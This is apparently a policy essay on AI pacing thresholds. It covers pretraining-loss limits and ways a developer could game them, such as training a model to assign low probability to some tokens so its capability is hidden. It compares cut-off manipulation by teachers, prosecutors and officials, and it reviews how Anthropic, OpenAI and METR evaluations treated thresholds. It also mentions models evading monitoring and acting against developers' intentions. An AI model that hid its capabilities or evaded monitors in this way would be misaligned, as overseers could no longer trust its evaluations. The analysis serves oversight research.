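A small error in the loss could give a developer much more time before it had to stop. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by about 0.156 a year. The two ends of Pachocki's range are 0.02 apart, which a model would have taken eleven months to cross at the earlier rate and would take about seven weeks to cross at the recent one. At the recent rate,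 a developer that overstated its loss by 0.02 would therefore gain about seven weeks.

An evaluator has much less latitude in measuring loss than in running a hacking test, because measuring loss needs no special prompts, tools or human opponents. But the result depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two systems predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. The one that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.90 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,250 reports 0.72. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the companies' curves but not the figures themselves, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the exchange.

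A shared test text would remove most of that problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could produce one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They are more worried about deliberate tricks. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z, and its loss would be infinite on any text that contained it. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a milder version. If a model gave a probability of one in a million to one in every 500 tokens, even though it could predict those tokens well, its loss would rise by about 0.028. That would hide about nine weeks of progress at the recent pace.

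Larsen and colleagues would therefore want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model further to bring out anything the company had hidden. But they expect disputes over what counts as a trick, since a company might have honest reasons to change its tokens or its training method.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's own curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. To show how much it misses by leaving out reinforcement learning, he compared it with a general capability score that Anthropic uses internally, in figures that oaoage reproduces:

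| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly equal losses but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

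Kaplan also thinks that loss is easy to manipulate. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he warned that developers could, at almost no cost, change their training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn to act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) cites a further objection from Kaplan's reply, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

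Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are closer to the dangers, but they leave evaluators much of the discretion that relying on loss alone would remove. Evaluators have to elicit a model's ability to evade monitoring before they can score it, and Anthropic has already found the speed-up in research hard to measure.

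Larsen and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but still support a limit on loss. They think it is harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and that developers could tighten the standard as tricks emerged. They worry more that companies would keep finding better algorithms while the limit held, and could catch up very quickly once it was lifted or someone broke it.

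### Limits without a capability test

Larsen, Lifland and Westover write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and proposes policy. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, sets out four ways for the US government to limit domestic AI development. They would start with the simplest and move on to more demanding ones, using either the second or the third but not both.

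| Option | What someone has to measure | Latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving frontier models | How companies use their computing power | Small |
| Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70 percent for outside users and 25 percent for safety research | Computing power, by purpose | Moderate, because purposes overlap |
| Only older models may help with AI research, perhaps those that finished training nine months earlier | The date, and which work counts as AI research | Small for the date, wider for the work |
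| Maximum level of risk, for example 1 percent existential risk a month | Outside assessors' estimate of the risk | Very wide |

Under the first three, a limit could apply without anyone having to find that a model was dangerous, so there would be no such finding to avoid. The second also has a safeguard against mislabelling. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so hiding work on new capabilities there would give that work to its rivals. The government would still measure capabilities to adjust the shares. An understated score might then get a company a slightly looser limit, which is a much smaller benefit than escaping a ban.

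Lifland and colleagues think the fourth option would be ideal if governments could carry it out well, but they concede that risk assessment is subjective and that a malicious or incompetent government could abuse it. A risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year. No experiment can distinguish a monthly risk of 0.9 percent from one of 1.1 percent, so an assessor under pressure to approve a model could choose the lower figure without lying.

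A later proposal turns the second option into a single cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. They model a 15 percent cap on the share used for capabilities research, compared with 64 percent in their example of a company today. They roughly estimate that starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI improving AI, by a year. A company at 18 percent could appear to meet the cap by relabelling three percentage points of its research as something else, so the auditor would need to understand the work as well as measure the computing power it uses.

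Amodei's proposed waiting period would measure time instead. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He assumes that every small improvement would trigger the wait. But under Amodei's wording, someone would have to decide which improvements were significant, and a developer could avoid the wait by calling each new model a minor update.

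Limits on computing power and time slow harmless work as well as dangerous work, a problem that a capability threshold is meant to avoid. Lifland prefers the limits anyway because he thinks disputed judgements about blocking particular models are unavoidable in the present state of risk assessment. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he trusts the companies' judgement less than the government's.

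### When nobody reports a crossing

A capability trigger has no effect if evaluators never find that a model has crossed it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, makes the general point that commitments of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that" rely on accurate evaluations. In the earlier example, the automatic ban did better than case-by-case decisions because evaluators still reported 60 percent of dangerous models. If they reported none under the ban, case-by-case decisions would do better even if leaders acted on only one report in ten. The nearest English precedent for a penalty both severe and almost certain to follow conviction is the one for fraudulent bankruptcy, which led to four capital convictions in 85 years.

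Frankland told the Commons that a perfect penal law would never be executed, because fear of it would be enough to prevent the crime, so he would not have counted a lack of convictions as a failure. An automatic ban might likewise deter developers from building the models it covered. But if a year passed with no reported threshold crossings, a regulator could not tell from the reports alone whether developers had held back or evaluators had avoided looking.

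## Do measurers in other fields shift results near a cut-off?

Economists have found that teachers, prosecutors and city officials also misstate measurements near a cut-off, although they did not all want the same outcome. These groups produce thousands of comparable numbers and seldom decide whether anyone lives. The Old Bailey juries would have little relevance to AI if people misstated measurements only when a stranger's life depended on it.

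### Teachers and the pass mark

High-school students in New York take the Regents exams, which teachers mark from 0 to 100. For many years those teachers worked at the student's own school. A student once needed 55 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for the standard one, though the state was phasing out the lower mark. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, by Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, examined 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took from 2004 to 2010.

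The researchers drew a smooth curve through the number of papers at each score, leaving out scores near the two pass marks. They used the curve to estimate how many papers would have landed near each mark if teachers had ignored it when grading. To estimate how many papers teachers had raised, they averaged the shortfall below the mark and the surplus at or just above it. Suppose the curve predicts 100 papers scoring 60 to 64, the records hold only 58, and 46 more papers than expected score 65. The shortfall is 42 and the surplus is 46, so the estimate is that teachers raised 44 papers. In the real data, teachers raised about 44 percent of the papers that would have just failed, or roughly 6 percent of all papers.

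Dee and colleagues found little sign that teachers raised scores to protect themselves, although officials judged schools partly by their pass rates. Teachers raised 60 percent of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before two new systems for rating schools began, and 42 percent from 2008 to 2010, when both were running. Schools that had missed their official targets raised scores about as often as schools that had met them. In an experiment that offered schools up to $3,000 per staff member for good results, participating schools raised 41 percent of near misses and the others raised 44 percent.

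Dee and colleagues conclude that altruism was an important motive. They infer this partly by ruling out other motives, since their data don't show who graded each paper. But it fits their finding that, among students at the same school who just missed a pass, teachers were more likely to help those who behaved well. Jurors also seem to have helped the thieves they thought deserved a second chance.

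How much latitude graders had also mattered. On the English exam, one extra point for an essay typically added four points to the final score. That could lift a 61 to a pass, but a 60 needed two extra points, and the pattern of missing scores suggests that graders were much less willing to make two changes. Even on a 2001 chemistry exam that was entirely multiple-choice and left almost no room for judgement, scores jumped at the pass marks, though by less than on similar exams.

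In May 2011, the state told schools to stop re-scoring papers that had just failed, three months after the *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice. The share of near misses at the 65 mark that teachers raised fell from more than 60 percent in June 2010 to less than 20 percent in June 2011. The next year, some schools sent their papers to central locations, where teachers from other schools graded them, and the share there was indistinguishable from zero. It was about 12 percent in schools that still graded their own papers. The students had not changed, so the difference must have come from the grading.

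Failing had fairly mild consequences for many of these students, because they could retake the exam. After the reforms, the share of students near the line who passed at the first attempt fell by 27 percentage points, but the share who passed within two years fell by only 11. So about three in five of the students who first failed because of the stricter grading passed within two years.

The teachers' kindness also had mixed results. Raising a student's score increased the chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but reduced the chance of completing the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. Some students apparently moved on without learning material they would have learned on a second attempt.

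### Prosecutors who wanted less, and prosecutors who wanted more

In the 1990s many US states passed "three-strikes" laws, which impose long mandatory sentences on repeat offenders. A prosecutor who thinks such a sentence is too harsh can instead charge a misdemeanor, a minor offence that the law doesn't cover. Bjerk (2005), in *Making the Crime Fit the Penalty*, found that prosecutors became significantly more likely to reduce a felony arrest to a misdemeanor charge when a conviction would have triggered one of these laws. Hjalmarsson, on the podcast Probable Causation, says prosecutors were almost twice as likely to do so. According to Bjerk, an analyst who overlooked this would exaggerate the laws' effect on average sentences by almost 30 percent.

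Prosecutors' choice of a charge that avoids a mandatory sentence is the closest modern equivalent of a partial verdict. The difference is that prosecutors have legal authority to choose the charge, so they can avoid the sentence without stating anything false.

Other prosecutors have used a threshold to obtain a harsher sentence. Until 2010, federal law required at least ten years in prison for trafficking 50 grams of crack cocaine. Congress then raised the amount to 280 grams. Tuttle (2025), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, compared the weights recorded in about 50,000 cases before and after the change. The 1827 increase in the value at which theft became punishable by death would allow the same kind of comparison for the Old Bailey. The new crack threshold is also useful because it isn't a typical round number. Cases had always clustered at round numbers such as 50 grams,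 but not at 280.

After the change, the share of cases recorded at 280 to 290 grams rose from 0.5 percent to 3.8 percent. The weight used in sentencing can exceed what police found on the defendant, because prosecutors can add drugs that an informant says the defendant sold earlier, or all the drugs that a conspiracy handled. Prosecutors can therefore reach 280 grams by looking harder for evidence or by accepting weaker evidence.

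Bjerk later suggested a rival explanation, that defendants with much larger amounts bargained their weights down. Tuttle's figures favour the view that weights were moved up instead. The share of cases between 50 and 280 grams fell by 2.7 percentage points, enough to account for about 80 percent of the new cluster, while the share above 290 grams did not fall. The 80 percent is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 48 to 114 percent. But the cluster was even larger in cases that went to trial, where no plea bargain had settled the weight.

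Tuttle also compared records from different stages of the process to find out who was responsible. Records of drug seizures show no cluster at 280 grams, but prosecutors' case files do. Between 22 and 30 percent of prosecutors seem to have taken part, depending on the method. In June 2013 the Supreme Court required stronger proof of the weight, and the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams in the prosecutors' files then fell from 9.1 to 6.8 percent.

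Prosecutors may have wanted longer sentences, more certain ones or a stronger threat in plea bargaining. The increase at 280 grams was larger for Black and Hispanic defendants (3.4 percentage points) than for white defendants (1.4 points), although the two groups' recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams had looked nearly identical before 2010. Tuttle found that a measure of racial prejudice in each state explained most of the gap, so officials can use their discretion to act on prejudice as well as to show mercy.

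### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

From 2000, China required 113 cities to report an air pollution index every day. A day with an index no higher than 100 counted as a "blue-sky day", and city officials' chances of promotion depended partly on how many such days they reported. For 2006 to 2010, the central government scored air quality in cities with automated monitoring systems out of 20 points. If *p* was the share of blue-sky days, a city with between 30 and 85 percent of them received:

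score = 20 × (*p* − 0.30) / 0.55

Cities above that range got the full 20 points and cities below it got none. Within the range, each additional blue-sky day in a year added about a tenth of a point. The score therefore rose gradually with the year's total, but each day either counted or did not, so officials had a small reason to report a slightly lower figure whenever a day came in just above 100.

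Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested for this with ten years of daily readings. They estimated how common readings were immediately below the cut-off (*f*⁻) and immediately above it (*f*⁺), and calculated:

θ = ln *f*⁺ − ln *f*⁻

Unmanipulated readings should give a θ close to zero, since nothing about the air changes at the cut-off. If readings just above it were two-thirds as common as readings just below, θ would be about −0.41. Ghanem and Zhang applied the test to measured pollutant concentrations instead of the index, because its formula can produce jumps by itself.

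For PM10, the airborne particles that caused most of the bad days, 61 of 111 cities had a suspicious jump. Chance alone would have produced five or six. Ghanem and Zhang did not find the same evidence for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely decided whether a day counted as blue-sky. A separate study, *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, also found a jump at 100 in 37 large cities. The jump was larger after 2003, when a national award began to require that at least 80 percent of a city's days be blue-sky days.

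Officials could have lowered the reported pollution without inventing numbers. The rules required only 12 hours of valid particle readings a day, compared with 18 for the two gases, so a city could discard its dirtiest hours and blame faulty equipment. Suspicious reports were also more likely on clear, still days, when residents would have had trouble spotting a false one by looking out of the window. This suggests that officials considered the risk of being caught.

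The test identifies cities where the data look wrong, but a larger θ does not necessarily mean that a city changed more readings. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) later estimated that manipulation accounted for between 4 and 16.8 percent of Beijing's reported blue-sky days, depending on the year.

### Telling a false report from a real change

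A city can also get below 100 by cleaning its air. Some cities closed factories or restricted driving when they were about to miss their targets, which reduced pollution for a while. Ghanem and Zhang argue that such efforts would produce a cluster of readings below the cut-off but not a sharp jump at it, because the readings also depend on the weather, which cities can't control.

Suppose a city closes enough factories to aim for an index of 95, and the weather varies the result with a standard deviation of 10. If the results are normally distributed, about 3.6 percent of days fall between 99 and 100 and 3.4 percent between 100 and 101. The difference would be hard to see. If officials then reported half the days in the second group as blue-sky days, that group would shrink to 1.7 percent and the distribution would drop abruptly at 100.

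The argument works only if people can't control the true value precisely. Regents students couldn't aim for exactly 65, because only graders had the charts that convert raw marks into final scores. A thief has more control and can stay under a cut-off by taking one coat instead of two.

US states set a value at which theft can become a felony, and most have raised it since 2000. Jackson, in *Punishment and Crime*, studied thefts worth more than the old threshold but less than the new one. Within 120 days of an increase, the average value of these thefts rose by 2 percent, or about $20. The most common increase in the threshold was $500, so this is the rise we would see if 4 percent of thieves each took $500 more and the rest ignored the change. Over five years, however, the average fell by 1 percent.

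Jackson interprets the short-run rise as a change in thieves' behavior. But the values come from police records, and officers or victims could also have changed how they estimated value. Prosecutors and judges can then move a case across the felony threshold in either direction. So a cluster of thefts just below the threshold would not by itself show whether thieves, victims, police, prosecutors or judges had responded to it.

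Iyengar (2008), in *I'd rather be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, found that California's three-strikes law raised the probability of violent crime by 9 percentage points among people facing a third strike, and led some of them to commit crimes in neighbouring states instead. Both are real changes in behaviour that even an accurate record of crimes would show.

Researchers have the best chance of separating the two explanations when they have a second record of the same thing, as Tuttle did with drug seizures, or when someone else takes over the measuring, as in New York. For AI, which explanation is more likely also depends on what the rule measures. Several models just under the European Union's computation threshold could easily have been measured honestly, but several hacking scores of 49 would be more suspicious, because developers can't predict such scores exactly. Even those scores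 could be accurate, since a developer might have tested its model repeatedly during training and stopped before it reached 50.

The jump test also misses some false reports. A city that subtracted the same amount from every reading would shift the whole distribution without leaving a gap at 100. Similarly, an evaluator who put little effort into eliciting each model's capabilities would report scores that were all too low but did not cluster just below the threshold.

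### A coup that officials would not name

An official can also avoid a cut-off by making no finding. In July 2013 the Egyptian military removed the country's elected president, Mohamed Morsi. US law barred many kinds of aid to a government if a military coup had deposed the country's "duly elected" leader. The State Department never said whether Morsi's removal was a coup.

Officials were open about their reasons. On July 9, the White House press secretary, Jay Carney, said that the administration had not decided what to call the events, and called the question "the elephant in the room". On July 26, the State Department's spokeswoman said that the law did not require a formal determination and that making one was not in the national interest, according to a briefing reproduced by the legal website Lawfare. A critic writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought the facts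 were plain and accused the administration of ignoring the law. The critic also objected that the statute was inflexible, and wanted the administration to ask Congress for a waiver.

Officials could stay silent because the law set no deadline for deciding. The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2023) describes other ways they avoided applying the law. In Honduras in 2009, they acknowledged a "coup d'état" but said it was not strictly a "military coup" because the courts and the legislature had been involved. In Niger in 2010, they decided that the deposed president was no longer "duly elected" because he had stayed in office beyond his original term.

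The United States suspended aid to both countries anyway, as a matter of policy. Officials accepted the immediate consequence but avoided a formal finding, which would have kept the restriction in force until an elected government took office. A voluntary suspension let them restart some aid when they chose. Similarly, an AI developer might be willing to delay a model but unwilling to report that the model had crossed a threshold, if after such a report only a regulator could end the delay.

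The Congressional Research Service lists ten takeovers after which officials applied the coup rule and seven after which they did not. The ten include one in Thailand, a US ally. Congress eventually made the consequence less rigid. It exempted aid to Egypt from the 2014 budget onwards, and in the 2023 budget it let the Secretary of State waive the rule for individual programmes. The Congressional Research Service asks whether the waiver will lead to "more forthright designation of coups", but it had no results to report so soon after the change.

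### Direction, size and motive

| Measurer | What moved | Estimated size | Likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York teachers | Failing scores, up to a pass | 44 percent of near misses | Helping students |
| Prosecutors under three-strikes laws | Felony charges, down to misdemeanors | Reductions almost twice as likely | Avoiding a harsh mandatory sentence |
| Federal prosecutors in crack cases | Drug weights, up to 280 grams | 3.3 percent of all cases | Longer or more certain sentences |
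| Chinese city officials | Pollution readings, down to 100 or less | 4 to 16.8 percent of Beijing's blue-sky days | Promotion |
| US officials on Egypt | No finding made | One decision | Continuing aid |

These measurers moved results towards the side of the line they preferred. Evaluators would therefore lower scores in response to a severe automatic restriction on AI only if they did not want it to apply. An evaluator at a public body who believed a model was dangerous might be tempted to raise a score from 48 to 50, as some prosecutors did with drug weights.

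The Chinese officials most closely resemble a developer that tests its own models, because they reported on their own performance, gained from a good result and faced little independent checking. No measurer in the table resembles an outside evaluator who depends on the developer for work. A closer match is the pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, who depended on the factories they inspected for work.

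Measurers seem to shift results near a cut-off even without a heavy penalty. New York students could usually retake an exam, and a single blue-sky day in China was worth a tenth of a point. Evidence is mixed on whether higher stakes make the distortion worse. Rewards for schools did not increase it in New York, but the jump in Chinese pollution data grew once an award depended on the data. Cheating by elementary-school teachers in Chicago responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives, according to a study that Dee and colleagues cite.

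Measurers sometimes distort results without preferring any outcome. Dee and colleagues also cite research from southern Italy, where teachers manipulated scores because they didn't bother to copy out answer sheets properly. An AI evaluator who skips the tedious parts of elicitation could similarly report too low a score without caring which side of the threshold it falls on.

We can't infer from these figures how many AI evaluators would shade their results. Researchers tend to study places where they already suspect a problem, and journals are more likely to publish a striking effect than a null result. Newspapers had reported odd Regents scores, and critics had questioned Beijing's pollution data, before some of the most detailed studies appeared. Even so, many measurers in these studies appear honest, including most of the federal prosecutors and nearly half of the Chinese cities. Dee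 and colleagues cite a study that found a bonus scheme for teachers in Israel had no effect on the manipulation of test scores.

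## Have AI evaluations come out too low near thresholds?

AI developers publish too few threshold findings for anyone to plot them and look for a gap, as economists did with exam marks and pollution readings. We have to ask of each finding whether the company chose to place its model above or below the threshold, and what it lost by that choice. Some of the best-known findings contradict the prediction, because the company said its model had reached a threshold or might have.

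### Thresholds that companies said they might have reached

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 protections, which guard against the use of a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and against its theft by sophisticated criminals. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections, but its policy required them unless it had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them.

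Anthropic added classifiers, which are AI systems that screen requests and answers. It said they used a moderate amount of extra computation and might block some harmless questions. It also added more than 100 security controls. Two people had to approve any access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. New limits on how fast data could leave the computers holding the weights meant a thief would need longer to copy the whole model. Anthropic did not say how much these measures cost. It had expected the change since the previous launch, so it had some time to prepare.

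Anthropic accepted these costs on an ambiguous result, which counts against the prediction. But the provisional wording let the company drop the protections if later tests came out low, much as US officials suspended aid to Honduras as a matter of policy so that they could restart it when they chose. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier commitment. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the commitment, since the company had never declared that Opus 4 had passed the threshold.

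At the same time, Anthropic ruled out the need for stricter protections. It later showed METR its internal evidence for the part of that judgement about how well Opus 4 could work on its own.

OpenAI has also reported crossing thresholds when it could accept the consequences. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its defences against misuse with every launch since. Those defences cost money and turn away some legitimate users, but they let the company keep selling its models.

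The precautions for Astra were much more burdensome. On August 7, 2026, after a few days of results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and said that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

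The restrictions affected customers too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in, not the Critical finding, caused the two-week pause. The large training run restarted on August 28, and Astra went on general release 27 days after the first announcement. Even so, OpenAI went public with only preliminary evidence when it could have waited until it knew more. A company determined to stay under the threshold whatever the consequences would be unlikely to do that.

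None of these findings kept a model off the market for long, so they provide little evidence of how a company would respond to one that did. The strongest pressure Karnofsky described came where Anthropic's old policy might have meant a pause of years. Anthropic dropped that commitment before anyone had to declare the threshold crossed.

Anthropic has also held back a model although no threshold required it to. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said in August that it would keep Model 2 for internal use, although the model appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public one. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it raised its February rating as well.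 A company determined to publish low ratings would be unlikely to raise an old one, but neither rating triggered a restriction, and Anthropic did not slow its development broadly.

### Older versions and harder tests

Other practices could make results too low, whatever the motive. Anthropic now reviews a model before most of its own staff can use it. Mowshowitz reports that the evidence for this review comes mostly or entirely from earlier saved versions of the model, which will usually be weaker than the version staff receive. Anthropic points out this problem, and says the review has to be short because testing the finished version thoroughly would leave a new model idle while the tests ran. OpenAI, by contrast, based Astra's published scores on a version with fewer restrictions than most customers would get.

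Evaluators can also have good reasons for choosing tasks that lower a score. Anthropic's CoBench tests whether a model can find the root cause of technical problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 50.3 percent and Model 2 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 percent. But it first removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could already do reliably, because easy tasks are no use for measuring a newer model.

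Suppose the filter removed 30 tasks out of 100. A model that could do all 30, and 62.8 percent of the remaining 70, would have scored about 74 percent on the full set. The filter would then have widened the gap between the model's score and 85 percent from 11 points to 22. That isn't misleading if Anthropic chose 85 percent with the harder set in mind, but a reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell whether it did.

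Two reasonable tests can also give different results for the same model. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench, but only 1.5 points higher on AECI, Anthropic's index of general capability, or about a month's progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal research and left out some general skills. If so, a threshold based on the index would have missed much of the improvement in the ability it was meant to detect.

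### A survey of sixteen staff

The best-documented case for the prediction dates from early 2026, when Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the resulting risk as very low, arguing that the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher there. But Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer measure how capable it was. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company instead relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff.

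In its original review of the same case, METR (2026) did not think the evidence adequately supported the conclusion. Anthropic had a fair reason to look beyond its tests, because once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't show whether it is just good enough or far better. But when Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 might help with weapons, it had acted as though the model had crossed the threshold. It did not do the same for Opus 4.6 when its tests could no longer rule out that the model could do a junior researcher's job, and instead asked its staff and accepted a reassuring answer.

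The survey also had only 16 respondents. Even if all 16 people in a random sample said no, up to about one in six of their colleagues could still disagree, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The respondents also worked for the company that the result would affect. The survey is weak evidence even if none of them shaded their answers to suit the company.

Staff opinion can also point the other way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal emoji polls in October, staff said on average that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The polls also did not measure the pace of AI progress, which is what Anthropic's threshold concerns.

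Converting one into the other takes several assumptions, which Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through. AI improves through more computing power and through better algorithms. If computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so speeding up their own work helps less than proportionally:

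speed-up in algorithms = (speed-up in researchers' work)^*a*

Cotra treats labour and experiments as equally important, which makes *a* one half. A twelvefold speed-up in researchers' work then makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, which is enough. If *a* is one third, the same poll gives about 2.3 times, which isn't. Cotra adds that improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so it might now take a speed-up of around ten to sustain the doubled pace. An evaluator could therefore use the same poll answers and put the company on either side of its threshold, depending on these assumptions.

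### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In August 2026 Anthropic had to say whether AI had doubled the normal pace of progress. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up in its public report, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

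A figure of 1.97 against a line at 2 looks a lot like 39 shillings against a line at 40. The important difference is that a jury that valued £50 in cash at 39 shillings knew its figure was wrong, whereas Anthropic's public statement matched its private best estimate. Anthropic therefore did not under-report in the strict sense, but it left out how close to even the odds were. If a company thinks there is a 45 percent chance that it has crossed a line, "not yet" is its honest best guess, but most readers would take those words to mean that the chance is much lower.

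METR's doubt was only about whether the models in use on July 15, the date the assessment covered, had crossed the early-warning threshold. It did not question Anthropic's view that the risk was low. Anthropic treats crossing that threshold as a possible sign that much faster progress is coming, not as proof that the danger has already arrived. That may explain why the company was comfortable giving a rounded public answer. It also means that crossing this threshold would have been easier to admit than crossing one for immediate danger.

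Anthropic had also just changed the wording of its thresholds. The August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The policy containing the new research threshold took effect in July, the month the assessment covered. The company said the old research threshold had been hard to apply. Mowshowitz found the new version harder to follow but acceptable. The change to the biological threshold seemed more worrying, because the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts and leaves out other ways it might help someone develop a weapon.

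If the prediction is right, we would expect companies to change a threshold just as a model approaches it. But that is also when a company first has to apply the wording to a real model and finds out which parts are unclear, which could be the reason for the change. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to judge the July models against the old wording, and nobody has published such a judgement.

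Mowshowitz expects AI companies to treat their thresholds loosely. If a model technically crossed a line but seemed harmless, its developer would change the line or otherwise ignore the result, and it would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed even if it technically fell short. On that view, low scores matter less than they would under a statute, because nobody will rely on the score alone. But a developer that ignores a result because the model seems harmless is doing what juries did when they committed pious perjury, and the developer itself decides what seems harmless.

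### METR's assessment of October 2026

From August 12 to October 29, METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

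Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 times or three times would not have surprised them. Their guess was that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimates of the pace compare as follows:

| Source | Period covered | Pace compared with the past |
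|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | To July 15 | Less than 2 times |
| Anthropic, private version | To July 15 | Just under 2 times, plausibly more |
| METR, from one indicator in the private version | To July 15 | 1.97 times |
| METR, main analysis of AECI scores | To October | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the scores | To October | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
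| METR, with other developers' models included | To October | 1.4 times |

METR's headline of "about twice" therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's August answer was too low, because the two cover different dates and METR's main figure is slightly under two. They differ mostly in how they present the uncertainty. Anthropic's public statement placed the company on one side of the threshold, while METR gave a figure close to the threshold and said how far off that figure might be.

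Unreleased models also affected the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report published with a model) estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that the card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7 times. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9 times. Anyone outside the company who judged its pace from released models alone would get a lower number and have no way to correct it.

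Whether 1.9 crosses the threshold depends on two further choices. One is whether to count the whole acceleration or only AI's share. If AI caused 80 percent of the extra 0.9, its contribution alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times. The other is which earlier pace to use as the baseline. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's threshold uses the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much. METR noted that Anthropic may have been in a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look larger. If the fastest earlier pace was 20 percent above the one METR used, 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

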